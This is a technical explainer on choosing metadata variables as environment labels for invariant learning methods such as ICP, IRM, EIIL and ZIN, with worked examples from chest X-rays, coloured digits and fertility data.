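# When a metadata variable can serve as an environment label for invariant learning

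## Environment labels and why metadata is used in their place

Invariant learning aims to train predictors that keep working when circumstances change. Ordinary training minimises the average error over one pool of examples, so the model uses anything that correlates with the right answer, including correlations that hold only where the data was collected. Invariant learning methods compare data from several conditions, called environments, and keep the relations that hold in all of them. They therefore need an environment label for each example, which records the environment it came from. Many datasets lack these labels but often have metadata, such as a date, a location or a device's serial number. Practitioners commonly use one of these columns in place of the missing labels, and whether that works depends on the column's causal relationship to everything else in the data.

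### An example from chest X-rays

Suppose a model takes in a chest X-ray and predicts the label $Y$, which is whether the radiologist's report will mention pneumonia. Radiologists decide this by looking for visible signs, mainly cloudy patches in the lungs. These signs are a direct cause of the label, and the direct causes among a model's inputs are its invariant features, $X_v$. The label mechanism, $P(Y \mid X_v)$, is the process that leads from the signs to the label. We assume for now that radiologists everywhere read the same signs in the same way.

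The image also shows a marker in one corner, a metal token or a line of text that gives the side of the body and sometimes the type of scanner. The marker doesn't cause pneumonia. But if a hospital uses a portable scanner for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, the portable scanner's marker and pneumonia will be correlated in its images. In a hospital that uses portable scanners for nearly everybody, the correlation will be weak. The marker is a spurious feature, $X_s$, which is an input that predicts the label through a relation that can change between environments.

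Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how much performance drops at a new hospital, using 158,323 radiographs from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Because of this gap, ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Another network identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, partly from the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

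To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, the researchers drew sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When prevalence was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on the hospitals that supplied the training data and 0.732 in Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because the images there included only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gap in the unbalanced set is far too large to be noise.

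Other kinds of medical image have the same problem. Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, trained networks to tell two lung cancers apart on tissue slides. A network trained without data from one medical centre misclassified 48 of that centre's 256 adenocarcinoma samples. When they added the centre's samples of the other cancer to the training data, but none of its adenocarcinoma samples, that number rose to 198, apparently because the network had learned to associate the look of the centre's slides with the other cancer. *Toward universal representations of the living* lists workflows, coding practices and local prevalence among the things that tie features to a site in this way.

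### Causal graphs

A causal graph helps to work out which relations will survive a move to another hospital. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For the X-rays the arrows are:

- hospital → disease → signs → label
- hospital → marker ← disease

The arrow from hospital to disease is there because hospitals serve different patients. The marker depends on the scanner, and the choice of scanner depends on both local routine and the patient's condition.

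A path is any run of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. It is open if statistical dependence can pass along it and blocked if not. A chain such as disease → signs → label is open, so knowing the disease helps to predict the label. Fixing the middle variable blocks the path, because once the signs are known, the disease adds no information about the label. A fork, such as marker ← hospital → disease, has a common cause in the middle, and it is also open until that variable is fixed. In data pooled from several hospitals, the marker and the disease are associated partly because both depend on the hospital, and that part of the association disappears within a single hospital.

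The collider, hospital → marker ← disease, works the other way round. It is closed until one fixes the middle variable or one of its descendants, meaning anything it causes directly or indirectly. Suppose two hospitals have equally ill patients, so that the hospital carries no information about the disease. Among images with a portable scanner's marker, hospital and disease become dependent, because a patient scanned this way at a hospital that rarely uses portable scanners was probably too ill to move. The rule in *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* is that non-colliders are normally open and colliders normally closed. A set of variables d-separates two others if fixing that set closes every path between them, and the two are then independent given the set.

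The result that matters most here is the local Markov property. Given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything that is not its descendant, provided the graph leaves out no common cause of the variables in it. The joint distribution then splits into one factor per variable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition* derives. For the X-rays the factors are

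$$P(\text{hospital})\; P(\text{disease} \mid \text{hospital})\; P(X_v \mid \text{disease})\; P(Y \mid X_v)\; P(X_s \mid \text{hospital}, \text{disease}).$$

A new hospital changes only the factors that depend on the hospital. $P(Y \mid X_v)$ does not, so the relation between signs and report carries over. The probability of the label given the marker, $P(Y \mid X_s)$, must be computed from several factors, including those that depend on the hospital, so it generally shifts.

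In the graph, the marker is independent of the label given the signs, so the marker would not improve the predictions of a model that detected the signs perfectly. Real networks detect them imperfectly. Zech and colleagues point out that developers often shrink radiographs to 224 by 224 pixels before training, which removes findings that a radiologist would use and can make a network rely more on cues like the marker.

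### Two methods that start from environment labels

Comparing environments is an old idea, though the term is newer. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) describes it as a natural experiment, with one environment as the control group and another as the treatment group. More recently, researchers have run the comparison over many candidate inputs at once, without knowing what differs between the groups.

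Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, did this with a procedure called invariant causal prediction (ICP). For every subset of the inputs, ICP tests whether the label depends on that subset in the same way in all environments. The linear version tests whether a regression of the label on the subset has the same coefficients and residual variance in each environment. ICP then reports the inputs that all the accepted subsets have in common. With signs and marker as two measured numbers, there are four subsets to test. The empty set fails because pneumonia is more common in one hospital, and the marker alone fails because its relationship to the label differs between hospitals. The signs alone pass, and so do the signs and marker together, since the marker adds nothing to the signs. ICP therefore reports the signs. The true set of causes passes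 its test with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the test's error rate, and whenever it passes, ICP reports only true causes. This guarantee holds for any environments that leave the label mechanism unchanged, though the answer may be uninformative. With a single environment, the empty set is a correct hypothesis, so ICP normally reports no inputs.

ICP needs a list of meaningful variables to choose from, and an image supplies only pixels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore put the idea into a training objective, IRM. Let $\Phi$ be a representation computed from the input, $w$ a classifier on top of it and $R^e$ the average loss in environment $e$. IRM looks for the $\Phi$ and $w$ with the lowest total loss, on the condition that $w$ is the best possible classifier for $\Phi$ in every environment separately. A feature whose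 relation to the label varies would call for a different $w$ in each environment, so the representation has to drop it. The condition is hard to enforce exactly, and in practice one minimises

$$\sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 ,$$

where the gradient measures how much an environment's loss would change if one rescaled the model's output, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. In a small example of theirs, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, and the noise in $X_1$ and $Y$ has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regressing it on $X_2$ gives $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac12)$, which is 0.952 in one and 0.976 in the other, so $X_2$ has to go. ICP would reject $X_1$ as well, because the residual variance differs, whereas IRM requires only that the best prediction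 stay the same.

IRM and related methods have a mixed record, even when environment labels are available. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) note these mixed results in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* and attribute them partly to computational limits. Under a hardness assumption they introduce, there are problems where an exhaustive search can find the invariant features from a moderate number of samples, but no efficient algorithm can.

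### Why inputs and labels are not enough

Environment labels are probably lost most often when data from different sources are shuffled together. Arjovsky and colleagues recount that the original NIST handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, and that the makers of MNIST mixed the writers so that training and test data would look alike. This discarded information about which features are stable across writers. Arjovsky and colleagues also describe a set of animal photographs in which cows stand on green pasture 80% of the time in one country and 90% in another. The difference between the two rates indicates that pasture is a spurious feature, but merging the photographs without country labels leaves only one overall rate.

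Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, give privacy limits as another reason environment labels may be unavailable. They also note that device and hospital identifiers may be plentiful even when it is unclear how to form environments from them. Their method, EIIL, uses no metadata. It first trains an ordinary model as a reference. It then holds that model fixed, assigns each training example a probability of belonging to one of two environments, and adjusts these probabilities to maximize the reference model's IRM penalty. Finally, it trains a new model from scratch on the inferred environments. If the reference model relies only on the spurious feature, the split with the largest penalty puts examples where that feature agrees with the label in one environment and those where it disagrees in the other. The feature's relationship to the label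 reverses between the two environments, so the new model learns to ignore it. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) summarizes the idea by saying that examples the reference model confidently gets right might form one environment and those it gets wrong the other. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still uses EIIL's inference stage but replaces the IRM stage that follows.

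*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) showed that no method, including EIIL, can in general infer suitable environments from inputs and labels alone without further assumptions, so there is still reason to look for a good environment variable. The argument starts with two environments of equal size merged into one dataset, which has two binary inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a binary label.

In one possible history of the data, $X_1$ is the invariant feature. It is a fair coin, and $Y$ copies it with probability 0.75 in both environments. $X_2$ is an effect of the label and copies $Y$ with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 2, which averages to 0.85. Both inputs then agree with $Y$ in $0.75 \times 0.85 = 0.6375$ of the merged data. In the rival history $X_2$ is the invariant feature, and $Y$ copies it with probability 0.85 throughout, while $X_1$ copies $Y$ with probability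 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.7 in environment 2. The average for $X_1$ is 0.75, and the product is the same. The other three combinations match too:

| Inputs that agree with $Y$ | Merged data | $X_1$ invariant, env. 1 | $X_1$ invariant, env. 2 | $X_2$ invariant, env. 1 | $X_2$ invariant, env. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.6375 | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.595 |
| Only $X_1$ | 0.1125 | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.105 |
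| Only $X_2$ | 0.2125 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.255 |
| Neither | 0.0375 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.045 |

No number of examples from the "merged data" column can distinguish the histories, so a learning method has to rely on a feature that may not be invariant. Ordinary training relies on $X_2$, the better predictor, and is right 85% of the time on the merged data. In a new environment where the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy stays at 85% if $X_2$ was the invariant feature but drops to 10% if $X_1$ was. Relying on $X_1$ instead would lead to the same 10% accuracy if $X_2$ was invariant. Environment labels remove the need to guess because they show which input agrees with $Y$ equally often in both environments.

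Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues extends this example to any merged distribution in which the spurious features are associated with the label. For every such distribution, another process generates exactly the same data but has a set of invariant features that includes a previously spurious one. In the proof, this second process draws the old spurious features first, then the label given those features, then the old invariant features given both. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these three distributions is the original joint distribution.

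The theorem's reach is limited because its proof lets the rival process use any mechanism. A researcher who rules out some mechanisms may still learn about causal direction from merged data. Peters and colleagues mention non-Gaussian noise and nonlinear relations as sources of such information. But the conclusion then depends on the assumption that rules those mechanisms out, which the researcher has to defend for the data at hand.

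EIIL's assumption is that the reference model has picked up the spurious feature. To see what happens when it hasn't, Lin and colleagues turned the two histories into images of handwritten digits, coloured red or green. In CMNIST, an existing benchmark, the label follows the digit's shape and colour is spurious, with the probabilities of the history in which $X_1$ is invariant. In MCOLOR, which they built for the purpose, the label follows the colour and shape is spurious. In both test sets the spurious feature agrees with the label 10% of the time. They reported these test accuracies in 2022:

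| Method | Uses environment labels | CMNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Ordinary training on the invariant feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

On CMNIST, EIIL does as well without environment labels as IRM does with them, but on MCOLOR its test accuracy falls far below the 50% expected from guessing. Colour is the better predictor in both training sets, so the reference model probably relies on it, and EIIL then builds environments that lead the final model to discard colour. Discarding colour is a mistake on MCOLOR because, unlike in CMNIST, the spurious feature is shape. EIIL's training accuracy on MCOLOR is 74.0%, close to the 75% a model would get from shape alone. Creager and colleagues had already noted that the ideal split requires either knowing the spurious feature in advance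 or having a reference model that extracts it.

### Letting a side variable define the groups

Some extra information has to break the tie, and Lin and colleagues take it from a side variable $Z$ recorded with each example. In their method, also called ZIN, a small network $\rho$ takes $Z$ and returns $K$ shares that add up to one, which assign the example to $K$ groups ($K$ is 2 by default). The model itself has a feature extractor $\Phi$ and one shared classifier with parameters $\omega$. For each group ZIN also fits a separate classifier, with parameters $\omega_k$, on the same features. If a group's own classifier has a lower loss there than the shared one, the features relate to the label differently in that group. The sum of these differences is the invariance penalty, and the full problem is

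$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\; \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\; R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi) - R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi) \big].$$

Here $R$ is the loss over all the data and $R_{\rho^{(k)}}$ is group $k$'s part of it. Training adjusts the grouping to maximize the penalty and the model to minimize the whole sum, so the model ends up with features that look stable under every grouping by $Z$. The grouping can depend only on $Z$, so two examples with the same $Z$ always get the same shares, even if their labels differ. EIIL, in contrast, can assign each example individually, using its label.

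Suppose that, in the binary example, we have the history in which $X_1$ is invariant, and $Z$ identifies the environment. Predicting from $X_2$ alone gives a loss of 0.610 bits per example with a shared classifier and 0.595 with a separate one per environment, so the penalty is about 0.014 bits. Predicting from $X_1$ alone gives a loss of 0.811 bits and no penalty. $X_1$ beats $X_2$ only if $\lambda$ exceeds 14, and beats the two inputs together only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 24. With $\lambda$ that large, even a slight change in the relation between $X_1$ and the label across the groups would heavily penalize $X_1$, so the result depends heavily on the choice of $Z$.

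With a suitable $Z$, ZIN can perform nearly as well as a method given the true environment labels. In one of Lin and colleagues' simulations, the spurious feature agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of a period and 70% in the second. ZIN received only the time index, and its accuracy in the worst test environment was 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for IRM given the true split and 57.3% for ordinary training.

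Besides time, Lin and colleagues suggest coordinates for satellite images and human annotations for photographs. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses the batch number of a gas sensor as the environment, and checks whether the link between environment and label runs through the sensor readings. ZIN's objective does not limit the choice of variable. Given the hospital, the date of the scan, the drug the patient later received or a column of random numbers, the procedure will return groups and a trained model. For that model to rely on the signs of pneumonia and ignore the marker, the label mechanism must stay the same as the column varies, while the marker's relation to the label must change.

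## The variable must leave the label mechanism unchanged

So far, the radiologists in the X-ray example have read the same signs in the same way at every hospital. If they don't, splitting the images by hospital changes the relation between signs and report, and a method that looks for stable relations then has a reason to discard the signs. A side variable $Z$ is therefore suitable only if

$$Y \perp Z \mid X_v ,$$

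which means that $P(Y \mid X_v, Z=z)$ is the same for every value $z$. This is the preservation condition. It allows $Y$ and $Z$ to be strongly associated overall. One hospital can see thirty times as much pneumonia as another, as long as the whole difference runs through the signs.

Lin and colleagues write the condition in terms of entropy, which ties it to ZIN's objective. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X_v)$ is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any classifier can reach when it predicts the label from $X_v$. Their Condition 1 is

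$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every split } \rho .$$

ZIN's invariance penalty on $X_v$ is $H(Y \mid X_v) - H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z))$, and it must be zero for every split $\rho(Z)$ of the data. This holds if $Y$ is independent of $Z$ given $X_v$. The split is computed from $Z$ and carries no more information than $Z$ does, so $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) \ge H(Y \mid X_v, Z) = H(Y \mid X_v)$. Conditioning on more information never raises entropy, so $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) \le H(Y \mid X_v)$ and the two are equal. The converse also holds. If $Y$ depended on $Z$ given $X_v$, it would depend on whether $Z$ falls in some particular set of values, and splitting the data by membership in that set would lower the entropy and make the penalty positive.

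Other loss functions give weaker versions of the condition. Under squared error, only the average label given $X_v$ matters, so a hospital with noisier labels but the same average would still satisfy the condition. The linear version of ICP also compares the residual variance, but it can still miss a change. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) gives an example with two environments where the label equals $2X$ plus noise, and the noise has the same mean and variance but a different shape in each. The label depends on the environment given $X$, but a test of coefficients and residual variance can't detect this.

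### What the causal graph must look like

Since $X_v$ is usually unknown, practitioners mostly have to use a causal graph to argue that the preservation condition holds. Heinze-Deml and colleagues define an environmental variable as one that is neither a parent (a direct cause) nor a descendant of $Y$ in the graph of the label, the inputs and the variable itself. They compare the requirement that the variable have no direct effect on $Y$ to the usual assumption about instrumental variables.

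The independence then follows from the local Markov property. Since $Z$ is not a descendant of $Y$, the two are independent given the parents of $Y$. $Z$ is not a parent of $Y$ either, so those parents are all among the inputs, and conditioning on them means conditioning on $X_v$. Therefore $Y \perp Z \mid X_v$, provided again that the graph leaves out no common cause.

In the X-ray example, the hospital qualifies as an environment label if it affects the report only through the patients it serves and the signs in their lungs. It does not qualify if one hospital tells its radiologists to mention pneumonia whenever they can't rule it out, because that instruction makes the label depend directly on the hospital.

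### What ZIN does when the label mechanism changes

Take the binary example again, with $X_1$ as the direct cause of the label and $X_2$ as the spurious feature, but let the label mechanism differ between two sites of equal size. The label matches $X_1$ 90% of the time at site A and 60% at site B. It matches $X_2$ 80% of the time at A and 90% at B, as in the earlier example. In the merged data the label still matches $X_1$ 75% of the time, so predicting from $X_1$ with one shared classifier costs 0.811 bits per example. Separate classifiers cost 0.469 bits at A and 0.971 at B, an average of 0.720. Splitting by site therefore puts a penalty of 0.091 bits on the direct cause, which is six times the penalty on the spurious feature:

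| Features the model uses | Loss, shared classifier | Loss, one classifier per site | Penalty | Total at $\lambda = 25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.00 |
| $X_1$, the direct cause | 0.811 | 0.720 | 0.091 | 3.09 |
| $X_2$, the spurious feature | 0.610 | 0.595 | 0.014 | 0.97 |
| Both | 0.495 | 0.411 | 0.083 | 2.57 |

When the label mechanism was the same at both sites, any $\lambda$ above about 24 led ZIN to select $X_1$, but now that the mechanism differs between sites, no value does. The model with both features has the lowest total when $\lambda$ is below about 1.7, the model with only the spurious feature has the lowest between about 1.7 and 27, and a model that ignores the inputs has the lowest above about 27.

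Lin and colleagues prove the general result in their Proposition 1. Suppose some split lowers the entropy of the label given $X_v$ by more than a positive amount $C'$. Then, under their assumptions, some other set of features has a lower total than $X_v$, so ZIN doesn't return the invariant features. The proof compares $X_v$ with the largest set of features that incurs no penalty under any split. The total for that stable set can't exceed roughly $H(Y)$, the loss from guessing without inputs. The total for $X_v$ grows by at least $C'$ for every unit of $\lambda$, so it is higher once $\lambda$ is large enough. The stable set need not consist of causes. If the marker on the X-rays were equally informative at both sites, the stable set would include it but not the signs.

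Lin and colleagues also tested a violation of this condition in a simulation where the relevant difference ran along a map coordinate. ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was 77.3% with the coordinates as $Z$. It fell to 26.0% with the model's own inputs as $Z$, which violate the condition because one of them is an effect of the label. Ordinary training reached 16.6% in the same simulation, so ZIN had lost most of its benefit.

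### When the variable shifts an unmeasured cause

An arrow counts as direct only relative to the variables in the graph. Suppose radiologists at two hospitals follow identical rules, and one thing they consider is whether they have an earlier image of the same patient. When the lungs show faint patches, they report pneumonia 40% of the time if an earlier image is available, since the patches may turn out to be old scars, and 80% of the time if not. The model sees only the current image. At hospital A, 75% of patients have an earlier image, and at hospital B 25% do. Assume that this has nothing to do with what the current image shows. Then

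$$P(\text{report} \mid \text{faint patches}, A) = 0.75 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.5,$$

$$P(\text{report} \mid \text{faint patches}, B) = 0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.7.$$

The preservation condition fails even though the hospital has no influence on how a radiologist decides. In a graph that includes earlier images, the path hospital → earlier image → label stays open when we fix the signs. A graph of only the recorded variables replaces this path with an arrow from hospital to label, so the hospital no longer meets the definition of an environmental variable.

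Unmeasured causes are harmless if they behave like noise. Peters and colleagues prove this for linear models and extend it to nonlinear ones. The measured causes pass ICP's test if the environments don't act on the label, its unmeasured causes or anything upstream of them, and if no open path connects the unmeasured causes to the measured ones. If half of the patients had an earlier image at both hospitals, the probability above would be 0.6 at each, and the hospital would be a valid choice again. This requirement is demanding for variables such as hospital, country or year, which tend to go along with many other differences. If the unmeasured cause is known, the simplest remedy is to record it and give it to the model as an input.

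### When the variable is itself a direct cause

Lin and colleagues state that $Z$ can't be a parent or a child of the label $Y$, and they attribute a weaker result with climate variables in a land-cover task to a violation of their conditions. Peters and colleagues allow the data to be split on any variable that isn't a descendant of $Y$, explicitly including causal predictors. The two statements concern different conditioning sets, so they don't contradict each other.

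Suppose radiologists take the patient's age into account, so age is a direct cause of the report, and we split the images by age. If age is also one of the model's inputs, it belongs to $X_v$. Once we know the signs and the exact age, the age group adds no information about the report, so $Y \perp Z \mid X_v$ holds trivially. This is the case Peters and colleagues have in mind. In ZIN, $Z$ is separate from the inputs, so $X_v$ includes the signs but not the age. The condition fails because radiologists treat the same signs differently in different age groups.

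Adding age to the inputs to fix this would remove ZIN's penalty on the spurious feature. A flexible classifier that receives both the marker and the age can fit a different relation between marker and label at every age. Splitting by age then gives no further improvement, because $H(Y \mid X_s, Z) = H(Y \mid X_s, Z, \rho(Z))$ whatever the split. Lin and colleagues rule this out by assumption, since their theorem requires that adding a feature never removes the penalty on a spurious one.

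ICP remains correct here but finds little. Peters and colleagues expect it to have more power if the splitting variable is not among the causes. In the version that tests conditional independence, the loss of power is severe. Age determines the group, so the set containing only age always passes, and ICP can report only age or nothing, never the signs. It is better to keep age as an input and look for another variable to split on.

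### Continents and fertility rates

Heinze-Deml and colleagues studied a case where the preservation condition is open to dispute. The label is a country's total fertility rate in a given year, from United Nations data. The nine candidate causes include infant mortality, under-five mortality, GDP per capita, education spending and the urban share of the population. The environment is the continent, in six categories.

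Fertility doesn't determine which continent a country is on, so continent is not a descendant of the label. The other half of the definition is harder to defend, because it requires continent to influence fertility only through the nine measured variables. Ideas about family size, for example, spread within regions and are hard to measure. If they affect fertility and still differ between continents after we account for income, mortality and the other measured variables, they play the same role as the earlier images in the hospital example. Heinze-Deml and colleagues call their choices debatable and mention variables for such ideas as a possible addition. They also describe work on Iran by Adrian Raftery and colleagues that gives some reason to think the omission is tolerable. Fertility there had begun to drop measurably by 1959, but ideas changed mostly in 1967 and later. This evidence comes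 from only one country and doesn't rule out lasting differences between continents.

At an error rate of 10%, their nonlinear ICP accepted three sets:

- under-five mortality alone
- infant mortality, imports and urban population
- infant mortality, education spending, exports and GDP per capita

No variable is in all three, so ICP's usual output is empty. The two mortality rates are so closely correlated that either can stand in for the other. Heinze-Deml and colleagues therefore also report defining sets, minimal sets that share at least one variable with every accepted set. One of the seven they found consists of the two mortality rates. If the assumptions hold, then with 90% probability at least one of these two is a direct cause of fertility, though the data aren't enough to identify which.

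They then left out one continent at a time and predicted the change in log fertility in its countries between 1973 and 2008. ICP's intervals, which had a nominal coverage of 80%, contained the true change for 88% of countries, compared with 61% for a random forest that used all nine variables and 68% for a baseline that took the average change on the other continents. This is encouraging for the choice of continent as the label, since a large direct effect of continent on fertility should have spoiled predictions for a continent left out of the training data. But each ICP interval is the union of the intervals from all accepted models, which tends to make it wide, and wide intervals are more likely to contain the true change.

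### What ICP does when the label mechanism changes

ICP should fail more safely than ZIN. In the two-site example, given enough data, ICP rejects $X_1$, $X_2$ and the pair because each predicts the label differently at the two sites. It accepts the empty set because the label is equally common at both sites, so it reports no causes. ZIN with $\lambda = 25$ would return a model that relies on the spurious feature.

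If the true causes no longer pass the test and all other sets fail too, ICP's output is empty, which is uninformative but not wrong. If some other set passes, ICP may report variables that aren't direct causes. Peters and colleagues show that these variables are still ancestors of the label, meaning direct or indirect causes, if the distribution is faithful. A faithful distribution has no independences apart from those that d-separation implies, so no two effects cancel out exactly. Under this assumption, no set passes when the environment acts directly on the label. Peters and colleagues therefore expect a direct effect to reduce the method's power but usually not to cause false conclusions.

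That reasoning applies to a test that always detects a real difference. Du, Xiang and Soloveychik (2023), in *Identifying Direct Causes using Intervened Target Variable*, ran ICP on 200 simulated datasets, each with five environments of 300 samples, in which the label mechanism changed between environments. ICP never recovered the full set of direct causes. Its output was free of false causes in only 30.5% of the datasets, even counting empty outputs, against a nominal guarantee of 95%. When some of the inputs shifted as well, this rose to 43.5%.

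A likely reason is that predicting the label from its effects makes the change harder to detect. Suppose the label is the sum of an offset, which differs between environments, and noise with variance 1, and an effect of the label is the label plus independent noise of the same variance. Predicting the label from this effect halves the difference in offsets but reduces the standard deviation of the residuals only to 0.71 times its original value. The difference is therefore smaller relative to the noise, and a test on 300 samples is more likely to miss it. Sets that contain effects of the label are then the last to be rejected, and ICP reports the variables those sets have in common.

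Du and colleagues applied ICP to real measurements of proteins in cells, using as the label a protein that the experimenters had manipulated in two of the three environments. ICP failed safely, rejecting invariance and naming no causes. An empty output is therefore a plausible sign that the label mechanism changed, though there are other possible explanations, and a non-empty output does not show that the mechanism was stable.

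### Relaxing the condition

A method can allow for some limited changes in the label mechanism. The mildest is a constant offset in each environment, which Heinze-Deml and colleagues mention as an option for the continents. The model becomes $Y = f(X_v) + c_e + \varepsilon$, where $c_e$ is the offset in environment $e$ and $\varepsilon$ is noise with the same distribution everywhere. The method estimates the offsets along with $f$ and checks whether everything else is stable. It then cannot detect a spurious feature whose relation to the label differs between environments only by a constant, and its predictions for a new continent lack the offset until some labels from that continent are available.

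Subtracting each environment's average label is a cruder way to remove offsets. Lin and colleagues normalise house prices within each construction year before using that year as $Z$, which removes differences in the general price level. But suppose price depends on size in the same way in every year, and houses from one year are larger on average. After the subtraction, a house of a given size has a lower normalised price in that year than in others, so the preservation condition fails where it held before. Estimating the offset and the effect of size together avoids this failure.

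Mey and Castro (2024), in *Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models*, allow much larger changes. They model the label as a linear function of its causes plus noise. The coefficients can differ freely between environments, but the noise must have the same distribution in all of them. One of their examples is a search for the causes of a disease with data from several countries. Poor health care, which isn't measured, makes a bad outcome more likely for the same risk factors, so a single set of coefficients won't fit every country. Their method fits a separate regression in each country and checks whether the residuals look alike across countries. They prove that, given unlimited data and some conditions on how the inputs arise, any set of inputs that omits a cause fails this check except at rare combinations of coefficients. Mey and Castro call the requirement on the noise arguably their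 strongest assumption. The method returns a list of causes but no predictor for a new country, because the coefficients there could be anything.

The label mechanism may also be stable in most environments and change in a few unknown ones. Peters and colleagues suggest fixing a maximum number $V$ of such environments and accepting a set of inputs if it passes the test when some group of at most $V$ environments is left out. With ten hospitals and $V = 2$, this means trying the 45 ways to leave out two. The true causes then still pass when two hospitals have unusual reporting rules. But a spurious feature also passes if its relation to the label is unusual in only two hospitals, so setting $V$ high increases the risk of accepting spurious features.

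All of these approaches look for something stable in how the label arises from its causes. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, look instead at the label's effects, which invariant learning normally tries to discard. Suppose that doctors everywhere prescribe antibiotics on the basis of the signs and the radiologist's report. For patients with faint patches, they prescribe them in 80% of cases if the report mentions pneumonia and in 10% if not. At a new hospital with its own reporting rules, we have no reports yet, but we see that 45% of patients with faint patches receive antibiotics. If $p$ is the probability of a report that mentions pneumonia, then $0.8p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.45$, and $p = 0.5$. The general form is the law of total probability,

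$$E[X_c \mid X_S = x] = \sum_{y} E[X_c \mid X_S = x, Y = y]\; P(Y = y \mid X_S = x),$$

where $X_c$ is an effect of the label and $X_S$ contains the other direct causes of $X_c$. The training environments supply the first factor in the sum, which must be stable. Unlabelled data from the new environment supply the left side, and solving for the remaining factor gives the label's new distribution.

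With $L$ possible labels, the equations require $L-1$ effects whose mechanisms are stable and whose averages differ enough between labels. Hidden causes of the label do no harm unless they also act on the chosen effects. In simulations with two labels and one stable effect, the method's average accuracy was around 95% in a new environment where the label mechanism had changed, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network. Stabilized regression, a relative of ICP, reached about 50%, because it rarely accepted any set of inputs and most of its predictions were guesses. Goddard and Xiang built these simulations to satisfy their assumptions. They also tested the method on a physical system, a tunnel with a lamp, polarisers and light sensors. The task was to infer which of three brightness levels the lamp's green light had, and a version of the method with neural networks beat the alternatives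 in all three test environments. The theory requires the effects' mechanisms to be exactly the same in every environment, and Goddard and Xiang leave small drifts, such as those from measurement error, to future work.

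## The variable must not be a consequence of the label

Some metadata doesn't depend on the label, such as a patient's age when the label is a diagnosis, or a country's continent when the label is its birth rate. But much of the metadata in hospital records does. The ward, the length of the stay and the date of the next appointment all depend partly on what the radiologist reported, so they are descendants of the label. Splitting the data by a descendant usually changes the relation between the label and its causes, even if every radiologist follows the same rules.

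### Why non-descendants are safe

Peters and colleagues came to this question from data collected under a single condition, for which ICP normally reports no causes. They considered whether a researcher could divide such data into artificial environments. Their answer is that any variable $U$ will do if it is neither $Y$ nor a descendant of $Y$, and so will any function $h(U)$. For every value $z$ of the function,

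$$P(Y \mid X_v,\, h(U)=z) = P(Y \mid X_v).$$

The local Markov property implies this for $U$, and so for any function of $U$, which can't contain more information than $U$ does. If the date of a scan is a valid choice, then so is the month or the day of the week. ICP's guarantee against false causes holds under any such split, though Peters and colleagues leave open how many of the true causes ICP can find with one.

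If $U$ was fixed before $Y$, it cannot be a descendant of $Y$, because effects don't precede their causes. This is useful because people often know the order of events when they know little else about the causal graph. The relevant time is when the value became fixed, which may be earlier than when it was recorded. A date of birth entered at discharge still precedes the report, but a rating of "severity on admission" may not if a doctor fills it in from memory after reading the report.

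Whether the variable precedes the label also depends on what the label is. The date of a scan precedes the radiologist's report. If the label were the disease itself, the scan would come after it, and very ill patients might be scanned sooner. Even if $U$ precedes $Y$, the two could have a hidden common cause, which assuming the local Markov property excludes.

### Where the argument breaks down

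The local Markov property covers only non-descendants. Bayes' rule shows what happens to other variables:

$$P(Y=y \mid x_v, z) = P(Y=y \mid x_v)\; \frac{P(z \mid y, x_v)}{P(z \mid x_v)}.$$

The fraction equals 1 for every $y$ only if $Z$ does not depend on the label given $X_v$. A variable that the label affects generally fails this requirement.

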